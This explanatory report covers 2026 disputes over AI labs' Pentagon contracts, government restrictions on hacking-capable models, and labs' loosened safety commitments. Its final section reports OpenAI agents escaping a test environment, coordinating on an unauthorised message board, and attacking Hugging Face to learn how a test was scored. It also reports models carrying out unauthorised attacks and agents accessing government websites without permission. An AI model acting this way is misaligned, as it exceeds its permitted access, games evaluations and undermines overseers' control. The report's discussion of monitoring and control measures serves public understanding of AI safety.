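Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic before the deal, and some employees quickly criticised the deal itself. Leo Gao, who works on aligning OpenAI's models, called the added restrictions "window dressing", and the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, asked for independent lawyers to examine the new wording. At least one senior employee resigned.

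Customers protested too. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store chart for the first time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

The amendment came three days after the deal, during this backlash. The timing suggests the protests helped produce it, though Altman described the change as a clarification of principles the Pentagon already shared. Competition therefore pushed OpenAI in both directions, since it risked losing a government customer to xAI if it refused the Pentagon's terms, and users and researchers to Anthropic if it accepted them.

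The amendment's protection against the use of purchased data is similar to what Anthropic had reportedly sought in its failed talks with the Pentagon. Warren asked Hegseth in July whether the Pentagon had offered any other company terms that it had withheld from Anthropic. If it had, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limit on surveillance than to the company asking for it. Or OpenAI's softer wording, which refers to intention and existing law, may have made the limit acceptable.

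### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 a contract document suggested that the Pentagon had also wanted OpenAI to loosen its technical safeguards. The Intercept had sued for the labs' final contracts and received a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003. OpenAI's deliverables included tested and refined "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

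OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This statement is narrower than OpenAI's because it does not cover earlier contracts.

Some evidence suggests that the version with the phrase was not a draft. The Intercept had asked the government to leave out drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as one. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate.

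Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but did not say when it would come. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there had been a mix-up and offered a full explanation, then stopped answering questions. A mix-up is possible, since government offices sometimes release the wrong file and a lawyer may confirm a document without checking it. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the signed page.

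The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, because even OpenAI accepts that the Pentagon proposed the phrase. The evidence that OpenAI agreed to it is mixed, and there is no evidence that OpenAI delivered such a model. The signed document is dated February 6, when Anthropic was still negotiating and Hegseth had not yet issued his ultimatum, so the Pentagon's wish for a more compliant model did not arise from the break with Anthropic.

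Heidy Khlaaf, the AI safety engineer who had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy change, thinks that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean something milder, since an intelligence analyst needs answers about bombs and pathogens that a public chatbot should refuse to give. Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less for the same reason. The danger depends on which refusals are removed, which the document does not specify. A target for the overall refusal rate would be a poor way to choose which to remove, because it would count useful refusals as faults along with foolish ones.

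### Google's terms

Google waited two months longer than OpenAI and got weaker limits. In late April it amended its existing contract to allow Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The Information first reported the terms, and other outlets have quoted parts of them.

Google's contract with the Pentagon says that Google does not intend Gemini for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for either. It also says that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

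In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He also said that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unseen clauses might undermine its promises.

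Google's clause on filters resembles Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Gov, which also gives the government control of the filters. However, Anthropic's contract combined this loose technical control with a firm prohibition. OpenAI accepted a looser prohibition but kept firm technical control. Google's published terms include neither a firm prohibition nor firm technical control.

In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. This suggests that its stated opposition to autonomous weapons had some effect on which projects it chose. That opposition has much less effect on how the Pentagon uses a general-purpose model Google has already supplied.

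OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms as OpenAI. If the Pentagon agreed to do so, Google did not insist on those terms. Giving every lab the same terms would have reduced the pressure to undercut rivals, because no lab could have won work by conceding more to the Pentagon.

### The protests at Google

In February, more than 100 Google employees asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for limits like Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). In April, about 600 signed a letter against the classified deal, and by early May the number was around 1,000. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called it "shameful".

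A similar campaign made Google leave Project Maven in 2018. This time the company told staff it "proudly" works with the military. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power.

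Google could also argue in 2026, as it could not in 2018, that its rivals had already accepted the same clause and that refusing carried legal and business risks. Google lost a contract when it left Maven, but the Pentagon did not threaten to exclude it from the supply chain. OpenAI's staff won changes while the deal was front-page news, but the clause had become normal by the time Google signed.

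### The May agreements and the replacement of Claude

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for classified networks, and it added Oracle hours later. Only three of the eight, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, were established frontier labs. Four mainly supply cloud computing or chips. The other, Reflection, is a start-up backed by Nvidia. It had not publicly released a model, and Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen it.

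Michael wanted several suppliers, with both open and proprietary models, Breaking Defense reported. Officials also hoped that the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. Trump had said in April that a deal with Anthropic was "possible", according to Noury.

The Pentagon described all eight agreements with the same phrase, "lawful operational use", but the contracts may differ. One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. Warren complained in July that Congress had received no details of the terms beyond "lawful operational use", and asked for the full text.

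The new suppliers replaced Claude quite quickly. Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, but he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The Pentagon was then defending Anthropic's exclusion in court, so it had an interest in showing that the change had gone well. Later reports of Claude's continued use in Maven make the figure even less certain.

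Even if the 90% figure is right, it measures how far the Pentagon had got, not whether the replacements work as well. Michael passed on users' praise for Grok and for ChatGPT, which had no clearance for top secret work in February, but he cited no measure of accuracy. Two months earlier, Warren had asked what tests the Pentagon uses to compare different suppliers' models on the same task. A commander switching models during a war would most need to know how they compare.

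### How much of this was competition

Competition weakened the contractual limits mainly because the Pentagon exploited it. Officials used Anthropic's punishment to warn the other labs, then hoped those labs' agreements would make Anthropic yield. The Pentagon had demanded the same clause from every lab before its break with Anthropic, so rivalry does not explain why it wanted the clause, though rivalry helps explain why a lab that shared Anthropic's concerns signed anyway.

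A joint refusal might have worked. When Altman endorsed Anthropic's limits on February 26, xAI had already signed, but officials doubted that Grok could replace Claude. If OpenAI and Google had both refused, the Pentagon would have had to choose between a weaker model and a compromise. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the labs "could have closed ranks" and instead let the administration play them off against one another. The labs faced the same choice as in the invented contract with a penalty, where a lab has reason to refuse only if it expects its rival to refuse too. OpenAI was negotiating in private while it supported Anthropic in public, so Anthropic and Google had little reason to expect it to refuse.

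All three companies accepted weaker written limits, though OpenAI may have gained better technical ones. If OpenAI's filters, cloud-only supply and cleared staff work as the company says, they could catch misuse that Anthropic's contract could only forbid. There is no public sign that xAI or Google added comparable safeguards in exchange for weaker written limits.

These agreements could add to the pressure to release models quickly, though none is evidence that a lab shortened its pre-release safety tests. Altman told staff in March that he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", Gold reported. A lab that thinks this way has to stay ahead of its rivals to keep its safeguards, which may tempt it to release its next model sooner.

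## AI that can hack: when national security concerns slowed release

Security concerns have also held models back. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public because it was too good at hacking. Less than six weeks earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. In December the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, reportedly asked labs to pause some research on codes.

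### What Mythos Preview could do

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking comes from its skill at programming. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and often worked out how an attacker could use them.

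Such a model can help defenders find and repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic judged that only the most skilled people were still better at this work. Selling the model to everyone would therefore have given ordinary criminals abilities that few experts have.

Anthropic made these claims about its own product, but some outside evidence supports them. Developers patched the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but thought it was unclear how much it improved finding them in practice.

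Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous answers, and because it wanted to give defenders a head start. It may also have had commercial reasons. The model cost two and a half times as much to use as the version Anthropic later sold to everyone, so it may have been hard to supply widely, and the restriction made the model famous. But those reasons would not explain why Anthropic chose recipients by how much damage an attack on them could do.

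### Who received it

Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Anthropic's rival Google. Access also went to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain software that critical infrastructure depends on. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million of free use.

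On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a successful attack on any recipient's software could be catastrophic, and that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Recipients also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. They later included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

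Giving the model to software suppliers first puts it where one repair protects the most people. A small hospital benefits when its supplier fixes a flaw, but it cannot use the model to check systems it set up itself. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools. However, the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and verifying and repairing them had become the slowest step, so giving more organisations access would have uncovered more flaws but not necessarily led to more repairs.

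The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist* repeats an April Axios report that the NSA was also using Mythos Preview, and that use had spread more widely within the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reuters could not verify the report at the time.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Before Mythos, the Trump administration had shown little interest in safety tests. By early May, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department had its own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and announced on May 5 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let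 CAISI examine models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should run the tests.

A draft executive order would have given agencies 90 days to test a new model, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the version he signed on June 2 asks labs for only 30 days and requires no licence or permission to release a model.

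Under the order, the Treasury Department, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to devise classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other security officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". A lab can ask for that decision while still developing the model. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the lab may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government could therefore see a model before the companies that would use it to repair their software do.

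Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a lab to train its model to pass them and gives attackers fewer hints. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the secrecy may let officials widen or narrow the reviews without telling the public. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

The shorter review is some of the best evidence that concern about a race reduced the time for safety checks. Later that month, Sacks argued publicly that the United States was in a global AI race and would depart from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). The link is uncertain because Trump did not say which aspects he disliked. A voluntary 90-day review might also have attracted fewer labs than a 30-day one.

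### Fable 5 and the 18-day withdrawal

Anthropic's own restriction lasted nine weeks, until it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public on June 9. The company gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. It may have finished them that week, but more likely it accepted a cruder solution. Anthropic had said the safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but for Fable 5 it gave up some precision by having the model's classifiers block many harmless security questions so that fewer harmful ones would get through. At least 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Fortune (2026).

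Anthropic took some care over the release. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and its own teams and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. But the company told Fortune that it had wanted to make the model generally available "as soon as we could".

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

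The government issued the order because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the report's only demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders cannot weigh the government's evidence against Anthropic's.

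Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress sets out in law. It also warned that recalling every model with this kind of narrow weakness would halt new releases across the industry. This objection is persuasive, since no lab knows how to make a model that nobody can trick. But the government had to act on a partial report about a model already in wide use, and a short pause is easier to reverse than a serious attack.

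The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, and staff to work alongside government testers.

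The recall could have discouraged such cooperation. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a legal expert asked why a lab would volunteer for government testing if it thought the results were wrong and could lead to drastic action. Anthropic responded by offering more access. This fits Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), in which people at the leading labs said in May that they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

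### Government review after June

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model," according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted fixed rules to replace these case-by-case decisions.

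In July CNBC reported that the White House might start approving which companies get early access to the strongest models. Anthropic had made that choice itself in Project Glasswing. According to a summary by Reporter.gr, an official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and said that all cooperation was voluntary. Cooperation under the June order is voluntary, but Anthropic had no choice about the export controls, and a lab that remembers them may find it hard to refuse a government request even when it is allowed to.

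The deadline for designing the voluntary framework was August 1. That month Kosiba, an NSA official, said that "a lot of conversations" were taking place with the labs. Defense One (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a model on government computers, or testing it for security. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. An Axios report from December, relayed in *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, said that the NSA examines more unreleased models than the public knows and sometimes slows their development.

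### How quickly rivals caught up

Anthropic wrote on June 2 that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but some were faster. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 by June. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Zhipu's open-weight model had reportedly caught up by September.

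The British institute tracks this progress by finding the longest security tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that later models beat that trend. Even at the February rate, the length grows by more than a third in nine weeks. Withholding one model for that long gives defenders a little time, but much less than many of them need to replace old software.

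In early September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra and rated its hacking ability "Critical" under its safety framework. According to Mathrubhumi, the rating means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI still planned a broad release, but initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

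The security company Irregular compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On December 1 the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that both models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute said the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

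The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The result is good evidence of what the models can do, but not of what an ordinary customer could do with them or how they would fare against a well-staffed security team. However, someone who stole a model or defeated its safeguards would face few or no safeguards, and many small organisations have nobody watching their networks.

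A model can also be dangerous when nobody misuses it. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Limiting access to trusted customers does little to reduce this risk, because the model could still misbehave when they use it.

By autumn the labs were restricting particular abilities instead of whole models. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access. Verified security professionals can use its best models with fewer blocks, while the public gets the same models with stricter filters. This lets labs sell a model sooner, but makes its safety depend much more on the filters working.

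### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and to prove who sent it. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and published it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Nobody relied on HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

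The labs were more secretive about their next discoveries. On December 2 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. It urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the NSA and two other government offices saw no immediate, widespread threat, though the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

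The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to confine the research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, which would let some work continue. According to the December Axios report, Google also received the request, and it is unknown which companies complied.

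In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They announced no pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) said the statement appeared to confirm that the research was continuing.

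The labs may have accepted part of the request without saying so. IRIB News, part of Iran's state broadcaster, reported in *هشدار NSA به اوپنایآی و آنتروپیک درباره تحقیقات رمزنگاری با هوش مصنوعی*, citing American and British newspapers, that OpenAI told researchers to stop such work outside limited teams. The source is weak, but its account is consistent with the joint statement.

The labs cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. If an adversary finds a weakness first, defenders may learn about it only after an attack.

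Her argument is strong because Chinese models are only months behind, and replacing encryption takes longer than that. The official American and British target for completing the replacement is the start of 2031. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A three-month pause by American labs would end long before most organisations were ready, and nobody would learn about further weaknesses in the meantime.

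The best reply is that each new research finding adds to the harm that a spy or a careless employee could do while old encryption is still in use. This is a better reason for small teams and tight security, which Goldwasser's argument does not rule out, than for a complete pause.

### A brake or early access

Security agencies could be slowing dangerous technology, or they could be getting powerful tools before anyone else. The NSA has a reason to do both, because it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Learning about a flaw early helps with either job, but once the flaw is fixed everywhere, the agency can no longer use it for spying.

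The June recall looks more like a case of security concerns slowing deployment. The government took Fable 5 away from the public, and the NSA did not keep the stronger version, Mythos 5, to itself. Parts of the agency lost access to it too, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions, according to Defense One (2026). The December warning also doesn't look like an attempt to keep secrets, since the NSA publicly urged everyone to abandon the weak encryption.

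Most of the lasting arrangements favour early access for the government. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, when the public could not. The June order lets labs give the government a model before their other trusted partners get it, and Anthropic promised after the recall to give officials more time to examine important new models. The known delays lasted weeks and applied mostly to public access. Apart from the anonymous claims in Axios and the cryptography request, there is little sign that any agency slowed the development of a model.

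Early access can still improve safety if officials find faults and the lab fixes them before release. But it also lets an agency that might use a hacking tool judge how dangerous the tool is. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models need review. CAISI has no spying mission, so it could do more of the testing without that conflict of interest, though it would need the NSA's expertise to understand some results.

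## Labs' safety commitments under competition

A lab may also promise in its safety framework to hold back a dangerous model until it has strong enough protections. This promise is harder to keep when a rival is about to overtake the lab than when no model is near a danger threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all written clauses for the case where a rival is about to overtake them, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

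### Anthropic's promise before and after

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies followed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February, described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic had, and no temporary measure was as good as those protections, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make it up. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

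A footnote made this promise conditional. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

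| Subject | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause training or withdraw the model | No general commitment to pause |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Stronger safeguards depend on rivals' conduct or a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | Required for AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
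| Public reporting | Summaries of test results with each release | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the new policy affects future protections. Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. It used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless, but now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind. Williams and Freund came to prefer this to a promise Anthropic would probably have broken, but they worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

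An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic will still delay. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In the second, it has "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic would wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

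Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a safe lead or if everyone else is careful. Neither condition is likely to hold at present, because the leading labs are a few months apart and a single careless or secretive rival is enough to make the second fail. The promise therefore does not cover a close race with uneven safeguards, which is the most dangerous case in the 2013 race model. Anthropic also promises to try to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at a similar cost, though not necessarily to delay for it.

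### OpenAI's and Google's clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

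Anthropic's old footnote had no such minimum. But if every lab only had to be more careful than the least careful one, safeguards across the industry could fall close to that lab's level. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the loosest wording of the three. In the February 2025 version, Google presented its protections as recommendations for the whole field and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later.

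### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other labs to act. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strongest protections, since RAND, a research organisation, had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

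The company was more direct about its rivals in other statements. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition is a large part of why Anthropic changed its safety commitments. Anthropic said that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The technical difficulty was real, but a lab with no rivals could wait until it had solved the problem. Cost may also have mattered, and competition is a convenient excuse for a company that wants to avoid an expensive promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

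The Pentagon's influence is much less certain. The new policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) discussed the dispute alongside the loosening of safety rules. The Pentagon could also have started applying pressure earlier, because it had been negotiating with Anthropic since the autumn. The administration it belongs to was also partly responsible for the "anti-regulatory political climate" that Anthropic blamed.

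The evidence against a direct link is better. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had set at least one of the new policy's safety goals by February 19, five days before the ultimatum. The footnote about careless rivals dates from October 2024, when Anthropic had no Pentagon contract of its own. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it used Claude, and there is no public sign that it also asked Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand two days after publishing the new policy, which would be unlikely if it had rewritten its safety rules to please Hegseth.

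Anthropic had also loosened its rules when nobody was threatening it. In May 2025, the same month it put its main security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic said the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk.

### OpenAI's two pauses

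In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

That month OpenAI also paused its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the model had failed in ways the company's existing tests missed, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

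OpenAI then stopped some of its training.

| Announced | What OpenAI held back | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access |
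| September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | Risk of unauthorised actions |

On August 7, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, at which its framework requires safeguards during development. It then used the August pause to strengthen its research systems and monitor them more closely. The framework therefore probably contributed to the pause, although the attack on Hugging Face might have been enough to cause it alone.

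OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes, and they must pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes. The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, but research, including work at Anthropic, has shown that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026).

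The September pause shows that the first round of changes was not enough. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company describes a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, as an "aspirational north star".

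OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the resulting controls. Frontier training now has no live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to escape from the isolated systems, and a central control can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

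OpenAI paused while its rivals continued, which is evidence that a lab can slow down despite competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution with Meta's acceleration. Sam Altman evidently thought there were limits to what OpenAI should do alone. In September he told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other labs.

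Self-interest may also explain some of the caution. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training can free capacity for customers, although there is no evidence that this was a motive. OpenAI also announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*. But the incidents were real, and they explain the pauses better than publicity does.

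The pauses were also short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the first pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November even though OpenAI had held back the version before it.

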